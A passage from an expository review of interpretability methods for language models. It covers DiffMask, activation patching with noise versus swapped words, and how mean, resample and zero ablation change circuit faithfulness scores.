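*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020), from the same group, applies the idea to graph neural networks, which pass messages along the edges of a graph. It gives another reason for a learned replacement. A network trained on nodes with many neighbours can become unstable when most of the edges disappear, even if those edges mattered only for normalisation.

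During training, DiffMask minimises the number of non-zero gates, subject to

D(y ‖ ŷ) ≤ m for every example

where D measures how far the new output ŷ is from the original output y, and m is a tolerance. The gates are random during training and often exactly zero. A token's attribution score is the probability that its gate is not zero, because even a gate of 0.01 lets some of the original vector through.

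The layer ℓ has a different meaning in each version. For inputs, the interpreter reads the hidden states up to layer ℓ and drops a token if the states at any of those layers justify it. The replacement always happens in the embeddings, so a larger ℓ only gives the interpreter more information. For hidden states, the replacement happens at layer ℓ. Heat maps that plot the two versions by layer can therefore look alike but mean different things.

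### What a hidden state still holds

Because attention copies information between positions, replacing a hidden state removes only what that position still holds at that depth.

A toy model reads three tokens, "very", "good" and a full stop, and stores the numbers 1, 3 and 0 for them. In each of two layers, every position adds the previous position's number to its own. The output is the number at the full stop after layer 2. Zero means "no information" in this model, so it can serve as the replacement value.

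| What becomes zero | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 4, 3 | 1, 5, 7 | 7 | |
| Embedding of "good" | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 1 | 1 | 6 |
| State at "good" after layer 1 | 1, 0, 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 3 | 4 |
| State at "good" after layer 2 | 1, 4, 3 | 1, 0, 7 | 7 | 0 |

"Good" contributes 6 to the output. Half of this reaches the full stop in layer 1 and the other half in layer 2. Replacing the hidden state at the second position after layer 1 removes only the second half, which is 3. It also removes a contribution of 1 from "very" that had already moved to that position. The total drop of 4 therefore measures what the second position held after layer 1, not the importance of the word "good".

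Experiments on language models show the same pattern. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) prompted models such as Llama 2 for the capital of Italy and replaced the hidden state of "Italy" with that of "France" from another prompt. The swap changed the answer to Paris in the lower layers, but in roughly the top third of layers the answer was still Rome. A score near zero for "Italy" in those upper layers would be correct for the hidden state but badly wrong for the word, because the answer still depends on the word.

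The depth at which earlier positions stop mattering depends on the task and the model. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the states of all earlier tokens with random vectors, accuracy on capitals held up if the replacement was in about the top 30 percent of layers. Accuracy on simple arithmetic held up only in the top 10 percent, and on questions about a paragraph, Mistral 7B's accuracy never fully recovered.

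*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) used a gentler replacement on Llama 3.1 8B. It swapped one token's hidden state for the layer's average over a set of maths problems. In an arithmetic example, all tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the network and had little effect after that.

### Counting digits

De Cao and colleagues tested DiffMask on a task where they could work out the correct attribution to hidden states. The model receives a sequence of digits and a query of two digits, and decides whether the first query digit occurs more often than the second. For the sequence 8 8 3 1 3 9 and the query (8, 1), the answer is yes.

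A feed-forward layer combines the query with each digit separately, and a recurrent layer then reads the results in order. The hidden states between the two layers have only two dimensions, so De Cao and colleagues could plot them. A straight line separated the states for digits in the query from the others. Since the model is also right more than 99 percent of the time, the feed-forward layer must pick out the relevant digits and the recurrent layer must count them. The correct attribution gives equal weight to every 8 and 1, one third each in this example, and none to the other digits.

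Erasure search looks for the smallest set of inputs that preserves the prediction. It always found a single digit, which in this example was one of the 8s. Two noise-based methods, by Schulz and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues, also gave too little weight to some of the digits the model had to count.

The table compares each method's attribution q with the correct attribution p, using two divergences. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both p and q with their average, and ranges from 0 to ln 2 (about 0.69). The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the average of ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), weighted by p. Since p is uniform over the relevant digits, exp(−KL) is the geometric mean, over those digits, of qᵢ/pᵢ, the fraction of the correct weight that each digit received.

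| Method | Jensen–Shannon | Kullback–Leibler | Share of the correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact erasure | 0.27 | not finite | 0% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 | 1.32 | 27% |
| Schulz and colleagues | 0.18 | 1.12 | 33% |
| Guan and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.88 | 41% |
| DiffMask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 99% |

For the example sequence, putting all the weight on one 8 gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.32, close to erasure's average. Integrated gradients has the same average as erasure but fails differently, since it gives the relevant digits some weight. The ranking of the two noise-based methods depends on the measure.

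When the interpreter in the input version of DiffMask reads only the embeddings, it keeps all six digits, because the embedding of a 3 contains no information about the query. When it also reads the hidden states, it keeps only the 8s and the 1, a difference the other methods cannot show.

This is an easy case for masking hidden states because the feed-forward layer processes each position separately, so no information has moved between positions when the replacement happens. In BERT, a great deal of information has already moved between positions by then.

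### Hindsight bias

Erasure's answer is correct in the sense that the model gives the same output for a single 8. But to reach that output from the full sequence, the model had to compare the 8s with the 1s. De Cao and colleagues call this problem hindsight bias. A search that starts from a known prediction can discard evidence the model needed to reach it.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues measured the effect on a similar task, in which a graph network decides whether a graph has more edges of one colour than of another. Erasure search found only 16.7 percent of the relevant edges. Their method found 26.2 percent when they optimised its gates separately for each example, and 100 percent, with almost no false positives, when they trained one interpreter on the whole dataset. When the correct answer was "not more", the per-example search could drop every edge, because the network also gives that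 answer for an empty graph.

Integrated gradients found 93.5 percent of the edges on this task, far more than its result on digits would suggest. But the scoring was more lenient, because it only checked whether each edge's score passed a threshold that Schlichtkrull and colleagues had tuned for the method.

Training across a dataset helps prevent the interpreter from discarding words in hindsight, because it must predict the mask from the model's current hidden states without access to the final output. This protection should weaken with depth in the input version of DiffMask, because the hidden states in BERT's last layers largely determine the prediction.

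Dataset-wide training introduces the risk that the explainer encodes the prediction in its choice of features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can happen when the explainer trains together with the model that predicts from those features. *Hide&Seek* (2026) describes the simplest such code, in which the explainer keeps feature 1 for class 1, feature 2 for class 2 and so on, whatever those features contain. DiffMask is less exposed to this risk because the model it explains stays frozen and cannot learn to decode the selection.

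### BERT by layer

Before turning to BERT, De Cao and colleagues checked whether their random gates could find good masks. They used a small recurrent sentiment classifier and sentences of up to 25 words, short enough to find the optimal masks by exact search. With separate gates for each sentence, DiffMask found an optimal mask for 33 percent of sentences, compared with 9 percent for REINFORCE, a standard way to train discrete choices.

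For sentiment classification, masking the input embeddings and masking the hidden states in BERT's top layer must give different results. A BERT classifier normally reads only the hidden state of a special token at the start of the text, so a mask applied after the last layer can replace the states of all the words without changing the output. For example, the classifier may need the word "good" in its input even though a mask can replace that word's final hidden state with no effect.

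In question answering, BERT instead scores every position as a possible start or end of the answer, so it uses the passage's hidden states through the last layer. In one of De Cao and colleagues' examples, the question is where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. According to the passage, the Broncos practised at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott, while the Panthers used San Jose State's facility and stayed at the San Jose Marriott.

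The two noise-based methods assigned most of the attribution to the answer itself, "Stanford University". DiffMask's input mask also kept other names and the mentions of practising in both sentences, which fits a model that compares candidates before choosing one. The interpreter needed the hidden states of 13 to 16 of the model's 24 layers before it could drop "Santa Clara Marriott", because the lower layers did not yet contain enough information to rule it out. This doesn't mean that the hotel's name was stored at its own position until then.

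Hindsight bias can also distort which layers look important. Schlichtkrull and colleagues explained a three-layer graph network that answers questions from several documents. The interpreter trained on the whole dataset placed 51.6 percent of the edges it kept in the bottom layer. Gates optimised for each example placed 0.4 percent there and 91.0 percent in the top layer. Removing all the edges in the bottom layer reduced accuracy by 26 percent, compared with 7 percent for the top layer, so the per-example gates ranked these two layers in the wrong order.

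### When the replacement carries the answer

De Cao and colleagues warn in their appendix that learning the replacement vector separately for each example can let DiffMask mask every hidden state without any loss. An explanation that keeps nothing would then get a perfect sufficiency score, because the model's confidence would not drop.

If every gate in a layer is zero, all positions hold b(ℓ), so the output depends only on b(ℓ) and the length of the text. For a single favourable review, training only has to find a b(ℓ) that makes the upper layers output "positive", and the model will then reproduce its original prediction even though every hidden state computed from the review's words has been replaced.

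A vector shared by the whole dataset cannot do this for every example. Suppose half the reviews are clearly positive, half are clearly negative and all have the same length. If every state is masked, the model must give the same output for all of them. The best compromise is a probability of 0.5 for each class, which has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69, from each original prediction. A strict tolerance m does not allow a divergence this large, so the interpreter has to keep some of the states.

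Sharing the vector doesn't remove the problem completely. If b produces "positive" by default, the interpreter can mask every word of a positive review and keep words only in negative ones. The same can happen with constants optimised over a whole dataset to do the least harm. A useful check is to replace every vector. If the model still makes the original prediction, that prediction came from the replacement or the model's default.

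A single vector can easily hold an answer. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained one extra input vector per text while keeping the language model frozen. With Llama 3.1 8B, one vector was enough to recover up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99 percent accuracy, as long as the model received the correct previous tokens at each step. On passages from books, the vector supplied about 4,900 bits of information on average, far more than the one bit needed to choose between positive and negative.

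The remaining errors often ruined the text when the model had to continue from its own output. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, therefore extended the target one token at a time and reached an average of about 1,438 tokens without errors. But placing such a vector before the original text made the model worse at multiple-choice questions. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vectors steer the model towards a particular output without giving it information it can use flexibly. A replacement vector could likewise produce the right label without containing anything like the evidence in the text.

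Some researchers use this effect deliberately. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) learns a mask and a replacement vector to change a model's output by altering only a few neurons, typically 1 to 5 percent.

The leak can also occur when a network generates a new replacement for each input. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* that learned replacements for time series can stay so close to the original values that they still reveal the class. They address this by training the replacements to resemble contrasting examples.

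Taking replacement values from another input avoids having to learn them. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) learns a ranking of components across a dataset and replaces the low-ranked ones with their values on a counterfactual input that has a different correct answer. Any answer these values carry is wrong for the original input, so they cannot make an empty explanation look faithful.

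Arora and colleagues' method leads the circuit-finding leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score measures how strongly the selected components favour the correct token over the counterfactual one. The complete model scores 1, so the selected components favour the correct token far more strongly than the complete model does. Arora and colleagues trained the mask to maximise this preference, whereas DiffMask has to keep the output close to the original. They acknowledge that the score has no upper limit and add a second measure, which counts how often the components favour the correct token.

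## Noise on embeddings versus swapped words when testing hidden states

DiffMask starts from an intact input and replaces hidden states to see which ones the model doesn't need. Activation patching usually damages the input first, then restores one hidden state or component at a time to see which of them recovers the original answer.

For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the method takes three runs.

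1. In the clean run, the model answers "Paris" and the researcher stores its hidden states and component outputs.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher changes the embeddings of "The Eiffel Tower", so that "Paris" becomes unlikely.
3. In the restored run, the input is still corrupted, but the researcher puts one stored value back, such as the output of one MLP block at "Tower". The model then recomputes everything that depends on it.

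The importance of a component c is

effect(c) = M(restored run with c) − M(corrupted run)

where M is the probability of "Paris" or another measure of the answer. If the probability is 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.35 in the restored run, the effect is 0.30. The score describes a component deep inside the network, but the perturbation takes place in the embeddings. A different corruption can therefore give the same component a different score, even though the stored value is identical.

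In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used this method on 1,000 facts in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 of the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs over a run of layers at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name.

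### Two ways to corrupt a prompt

Meng and colleagues used Gaussian noising, which adds random numbers to the embedding of every token in the subject:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, (3σ)² I)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's embeddings, so the noise is three times as large as their normal variation. If the entries of an embedding average about zero, the noisy vector is about √10, or 3.2, times as long as the original and has a cosine similarity of about 0.32 with it. That similarity is lower than with a soft mask that keeps only a fifth of the entries.

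When Meng and colleagues weakened the noise to one standard deviation, it had very little effect on the answer, so there was almost nothing to restore. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that noise even slightly weaker than usual can let the model recover the correct answer. Meng and colleagues also tried noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings, and noise on one more token after the subject. The overall pattern held, but none of these checks swapped in real words.

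Symmetric token replacement swaps the key words for related ones with the same number of tokens, so "The Eiffel Tower" might become "The Colosseum". It applies the counterfactual replacement from the first section to the input. The corrupted prompt is an ordinary sentence with its own answer, "Rome", so either prompt in a pair can serve as the clean one.

A second answer also lets researchers measure the logit difference, which is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". They often rescale it so that 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is full recovery. Noise doesn't produce a specific wrong answer, so researchers comparing the two corruptions have to use "Rome" from the swapped prompt.

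### Recalling facts in GPT-2 XL

Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to embeddings with swapping words in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as a pair about which cities the Eiffel Tower and the Kinkakuji Temple are in. In their main test, they restored five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time at the subject's last token.

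The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, in line with the earlier result, but the peak was barely visible with swapped names. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

One possible reason is that after a swap, every component the researcher has not restored still pushes the output toward "Kyoto", while after noise, those components may not favor any particular answer. A partial restoration would then have less to counteract after noise.

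Part of the peak also comes from restoring several blocks together. With noise, the peak effect of restoring five blocks at once was 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects. Restoring single blocks produced only a weak peak with either corruption.

Swapping words weakened the evidence for particular layers, but it strengthened the evidence for another part of the original conclusion, that the subject's last token matters most. Measured by probability, the total effect at that token was 4.33 times the effect at the subject's middle tokens with swaps and 1.74 times with noise. Measured by logit difference, the ratios were 1.22 with swaps and 0.77 with noise.

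### Indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI), now a standard test case for circuits. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object (IO). S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the subject, John. A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other.

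GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this well. Across 100,000 prompts, it gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3 percent of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task on this model.

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads. The table lists the types that matter here. In "9.6", the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

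| Type | Heads discussed here | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.10, 3.0 | At S2, attend to S1 and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5 | At S2, attend to the token after S1 and give a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last position, attend to S2 and turn the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last position, attend to IO and copy it to the output |
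| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names but lower their logits |

Zhang and Nanda corrupted only S2, either with noise or by replacing "John" with "Mary". The replacement makes "John" the correct answer. They restored one head at a time and averaged over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. They used three measures, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clean run's output. A minus sign marks heads that appeared to harm performance.

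| Measure | Detected with both | Only with swapped names | Only with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, −10.7, −11.10 | None | 3.0 |
| Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, −10.7 | 8.10, 9.9 | 3.0, −0.10, −11.10 |
| KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, −10.7, −11.10 | 8.10, 9.9 | −0.10 |

The two corruptions always detect different sets of heads, but the sets differ by only one head when the effect is measured by logit difference. They differ more with the other measures, partly because a swap leaves the original answer with an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most 0.03. Restoring head 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022, but detection required a drop of 0.027, so the head was missed. Noise leaves the probability at 0.13, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by more.

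Both corruptions missed two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 10.0, on every measure. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted S1 and IO instead, nearly every combination of corruption and measure detected all three. With the logit difference, noise and random names then identified the same five heads, the name movers and negative name movers, but no S-inhibition heads. In this experiment, which word they corrupted mattered more than how they corrupted it.

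### Whether noise breaks the mechanism

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise, besides removing information, may push the hidden states off-distribution, so that later heads stop working as usual. To test this, they checked how the name movers divide their attention when S2 is corrupted, and whether restoring the value vectors of the S-inhibition heads recovers the correct answer.

| Run | Name movers' average attention | Logit difference after restoring S-inhibition values (1 = full recovery) |
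|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.58 on IO | |
| Swapped names | Same pattern, with the two names' roles reversed | 1.04 |
| Noise | 0.26 on IO, 0.21 on S1 | 0.49 |

The attention weights alone are weak evidence. If noise makes S2 unreadable, the model has no information about which name is repeated, and even a working mechanism might divide its attention between the two names. A prompt with a third name at S2, such as "Alice gave a drink to", would help distinguish a broken mechanism from missing information because it removes the repetition without adding noise.

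The failed repair after noise is harder to explain this way. The S-inhibition heads supply most of what the name movers need to choose between the names. Restoring these heads is enough after a word swap, but recovers only about half of the logit difference after noise. Zhang and Nanda think other corrupted information still reaches the name movers.

On clean prompts, head 0.10 attends from S2 to S1 and helps with the task. Because it is in the first layer, it reads the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappears. Restoring its clean output then makes the answer worse according to probability and KL divergence, so the head wrongly appears harmful. This didn't happen with swapped names.

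Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory or inflated. They recommend swapping words where possible and using noise when no suitable match exists. Some later papers present the finding as stronger. For example, *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) says it demonstrates that noise can lead to illusory results, and *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) cites it as a reason to avoid noise altogether.

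Sometimes swapping gives the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP blocks in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J during simple arithmetic. For addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. For multiplication, the two were nearly the same. Competition from unrestored components cannot explain these results, since it should weaken the peak after a swap here too.

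On another task, noise gave less consistent results. GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a number above 45. When the effect was measured by the logit difference, swapping "45" for "01" detected five heads and noise detected eight, and three heads were detected by both. Four of the five heads detected by the swap also appear in earlier, more detailed studies of this task. With noise, head 6.1 seemed harmful according to the logit difference but helpful according to probability.

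### Noise in newer models

Noise is still used, although Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that it had fallen out of use. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, used noise at three standard deviations on Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B, with one random draw per fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same strength.

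Recent comparisons with matched pairs mostly use models that answer questions about images. Golovanevsky and colleagues tested BLIP with pairs of photographs that differ in one respect, such as one of a puppy lying on grass and one of a goat lying on grass. Testing with matched pairs identified MLP blocks in the middle layers as important, while testing with noise identified only the last layer. They concluded that noise is unreliable, partly because earlier research had found the middle layers important. But that research includes the experiment by Meng and colleagues, which also used noise.

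Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, found closer agreement. They asked three models whether a request was safe given an image, using pairs of images that differ only in a small region, for example in the colour of a traffic light. Noise on the image's embeddings was often too weak to be a useful test. It changed the verdict from unsafe to safe for only 28 of 66 pairs, even with three draws of noise for each.

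When noise changed the verdict, it gave nearly the same location as the matched images. The location is the first layer at which restoring the last token's hidden state recovered more than half of the original verdict. In the three models, this was layer 45, 19 and 24 with noise, and 44, 18 and 26 with matched images. This is good evidence that noise can find the right layer, although it covers only the 62 of 198 runs in which noise changed the verdict.

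The choice of corruption can also reverse a conclusion. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-4B to name the object in a photograph. They then replaced the hidden states of the question's words, in every layer, with those from a run on a photograph of a different object. The answer still matched the original photograph in 96.7 percent of cases, so these hidden states seemed not to matter.

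Next, they gave the model an image of random pixels and inserted the question's hidden states from a run on a real photograph. The model named the photographed object correctly 81.9 percent of the time. The question's hidden states do contain the object's identity, but the model follows the image when the two conflict. Salazar and colleagues warn that corrupting an image can activate mechanisms the model does not normally use. The same problem could arise with noise on embeddings, though this experiment did not test that directly because the random pixels were in the image itself.

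### What a restoration can miss

Restoring components one at a time can miss some of them even with a perfect corruption. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that needs correct signals from both A and B. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. Inserting a corrupted value into A in the clean run breaks the answer, so this reverse test finds A. If either A or B is enough on its own, the reverse test misses them and restoration finds both.

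Swapping words also misses anything the two prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that detect that the sentence is about a political leader or that the answer should be a country, because those components have the same outputs in both runs.

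Suppose the only possible next words are "Germany", "America" and "the", and all start with a logit of 0. One component adds 2 to the logit of the named leader's country. A second adds 2 to the logits of both countries because the answer should be a country. Swapping the names changes only the first component's output, while we assume that noise removes both components' contributions.

| Component restored | Rise in the probability of "Germany" after a swap | Rise after noise |
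|---|---|---|
| Identifies the leader's country | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Favours countries in general | 0 | 0.13 |

Noise reveals the second component only because the measure is probability. The component raises the logits of "Germany" and "America" equally, so its effect on the difference between them is zero for both corruptions. Someone who wants to know how the model tells the leaders apart has good reason to exclude this component, but someone who wants to understand the whole mechanism needs other prompts.

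Different word swaps can change different features of a prompt. For "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest "The Louvre is in" to find where the model handles the landmark, and the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" to find where it represents the language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" shows which components determine the kind of fact the model retrieves.

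## Mean, resample and zero ablation of one GPT-2 circuit

Activation patching usually measures one component at a time. Researchers test a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remains. The most studied example is Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. The circuit's score depends on the values that replace the ablated activations and on several seemingly minor choices.

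### How to score a circuit

For a prompt x, let d(x) be the full model's logit difference between the correct name and the other name. Let d_C(x) be the same difference after everything outside the circuit C has taken its replacement value. Wang and colleagues' score is the share of the difference that survives:

logit difference recovered = 100% · E[d_C(x)] / E[d(x)]

Here E is the average over prompts. A score of 100 percent means the circuit favours the correct name as strongly as the full model does. A score above 100 percent means it favours the correct name more strongly, and a negative score means it favours the wrong name. Wang and colleagues reported 87 percent, so the circuit alone kept about 3.1 of the full model's average difference of 3.56.

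Mean ablation replaced head outputs with their means over prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These prompts have the same structure as the originals but repeat no name, so the replacement removes the information about which name is repeated. Each token position had its own mean, based on about seven prompts for each of 15 sentence templates. Heads in the circuit kept their real outputs only at the positions where the circuit needs them. A name mover, for example, kept its output at the last position and took the mean everywhere else.

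Some newer papers also subtract the score of a model with everything ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 paper on circuits of single neurons, uses

faithfulness = (E[m(C)] − E[m(∅)]) / (E[m(M)] − E[m(∅)])

where m is any measure of the behaviour, M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit. The two formulas agree when the empty circuit scores zero, as it roughly should with random names. They can differ a lot when the replacement values come from a prompt with the opposite answer. Suppose the full model's difference is 3.5, the empty circuit's is −3.5 and the circuit's is 0. The circuit then recovers 0 percent by the first formula and 50 percent by the second.

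### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two tested their circuits the same way. They then kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied the test.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Use values from another three-name prompt instead of the mean | Lower, though the difference is statistically significant only when ablating heads |
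| Ablate connections outside the circuit instead of heads | Much higher |
| Ablate at every position instead of using the circuit's chosen positions | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the mean | Higher with each increase |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |
| Test only prompts that name the subject first | Higher than for prompts that name the indirect object first |

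Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it as a set of heads. Keeping a head also keeps its connections to every other head in the circuit, including connections that the circuit leaves out. When Miller and colleagues ablated those connections too, at the chosen positions, the median score was well over 100 percent. This test matches the original hypothesis most closely, so the result counts against that hypothesis. The omitted connections must, on balance, reduce how strongly the model favors the correct name.

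The score also rises when the mean is taken over more prompts. A mean over a few prompts can still contain traces of the names in them, which may push the output towards particular wrong answers. A larger set should average these traces away, which would explain the rise.

A two-prompt example shows why the order of averaging matters. Suppose the full model's logit differences are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the differences first gives 2.0/2.25, or 89 percent. Computing the percentages first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average to 138 percent. If the full model barely prefers the correct name on a prompt, the denominator is close to zero and that prompt's percentage can be very large.

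Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without these outliers, the scores for the middle half of the prompts span up to 50 percentage points. A good average can therefore come from very high scores balancing very low ones. But a mechanism that really carried out the task should do so on most individual prompts.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's under resample ablation. The IOI circuit failed to match the model even on some ordinary prompts from its own task. So did a circuit for completing docstrings, the descriptions of functions in Python code.

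### A transformer whose program is known

Nobody knows the true circuit for IOI, so a low score could mean that either the circuit or the test is wrong. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such model, X-Proportion, reads a string of letters and outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x" at each position. For "y x z x w", the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4.

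The model has two layers, but the program uses only the MLP block in the first and the attention head in the second. The head receives information from the MLP block and directly from the input. The direct connection carries the letters and their positions, but the head uses only the positions.

Suppose a test replaces the values passed along the direct connection. Resample ablation inserts the values from another string, such as "z w w y x". This changes the letters but keeps the position information, which is all the head needs from this connection, so the output stays the same and the test leaves the connection out of the circuit. Zero ablation erases the position information as well, so the head can no longer identify which letters came earlier. The output is then wrong, and the test counts the connection as essential.

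The result of mean ablation could depend on whether the mean is taken separately at each position, which preserves the position information exactly, or over all positions, which destroys it by giving every position the same value.

This ambiguity had already affected a benchmark. Conmy and colleagues, who developed the automated circuit finder ACDC, tested three search algorithms on X-Proportion and another compiled model. The algorithms used resample ablation or an approximation to it, but the reference circuits were those that zero ablation requires. All three algorithms seemed to miss parts of these circuits. Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuits to those that resample ablation requires, and adapted two of the algorithms to score connections instead of whole components. All three then recovered both circuits perfectly.

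### How the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts has no single best circuit, because the ablation partly defines the task. For X-Proportion, zero ablation gives the right circuit if working out the position of each letter is part of the task, while resample ablation does if the positions are taken as given.

Every prompt in the IOI dataset calls for a name, so a mean over similar prompts preserves the signal that a name should come next, and the circuit only has to select the right one. With zero ablation, the circuit also has to compute that the answer should be a name. A mean over ordinary web text would remove much of this shared context too, so the term "mean ablation" is ambiguous unless the researcher also specifies which inputs were averaged.

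This argument does not justify every difference in the table. Using too few prompts for the mean, or averaging percentages with tiny denominators, does not define a different task that someone might care about. Miller and colleagues themselves say that some choices have a right answer, since a circuit described as connections at particular positions should be tested on those connections at those positions.

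A circuit in Pythia 2.8B for recalling facts about athletes gives the most extreme result. The model has to complete prompts such as "Fact: Phil Simms plays the sport of" with football, basketball or baseball. The circuit scores far better with mean ablation than with resample ablation, which reduces its accuracy to zero.

Mean ablation of the entire model gives about 33 percent accuracy, the same as guessing among three sports. Resample ablation of the entire model gives 0 percent because the replacement values always come from an athlete in a different sport. These values supply a specific wrong answer, which the circuit has to overcome.

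Miller and colleagues do not think this refutes the original research, which aimed to find where the model looks up an athlete's sport, not every component needed to produce the answer. The location could be correct even if the lookup alone is too weak to outweigh a competing answer from the rest of the model. They also found that ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with both replacements, which supports this narrower claim about location.

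Mean ablation can be a harsher test than resampling. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) searches for docstring circuits by replacing connections with their values on a matched prompt. Under mean ablation, two of these circuits, in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, had an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama 3.2 1B still scored 0.92. The paper suggests that circuits become more sensitive to the replacement as more connections are ablated.

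### The case against the mean

Some researchers see mean ablation only as a way to approximate the average result of many resampled runs with less computation. A single resampled run takes no more computation than a run with the mean, but its result depends on the prompt that supplied the replacement values, so a reliable score needs many runs.

Mean ablation gives exactly the average result of resample ablation if the rest of the model is linear, but it can be badly off otherwise. Suppose the ablated part outputs 0 on half of all inputs and 2 on the other half, and a later component takes this output x and computes max(0, x − 1). With resample ablation, the later component outputs 0 or 1, averaging 0.5. With mean ablation, x is always 1, so the later component always outputs 0.

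Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised broader objections in 2022 when it introduced *Causal scrubbing*, a stricter way to test explanations of a model. The method replaces each activation with one that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. If a component supposedly detects whether a number is even, its value on one even number should work just as well for another. The value of a component that supposedly doesn't matter should be replaceable with its value on any input from the dataset.

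Redwood prefers this kind of resampling to zero and mean ablation for three reasons. The first is the usual concern that zeros and means can both be off-distribution. For example, a component that outputs 1 and −1 equally often has a mean of 0, which later components may never receive in normal operation.

Mean ablation can also affect the score arbitrarily. Suppose a model that predicts a number happens to give larger answers when an unimportant component is set to its mean. Ablating the component makes predictions worse on data where they are normally too high, so the component looks useful, but it improves predictions on data where they are normally too low.

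The last objection is that a constant removes variation that other components may respond to. In Redwood's example, a model trained with dropout normally relies on components M1 and M2. When M2 outputs zero, the model uses M3 as a backup and does almost as well. If M2's mean is zero, mean ablation triggers the backup and M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling instead gives the model a wrong but active signal from M2, and the model's performance falls.

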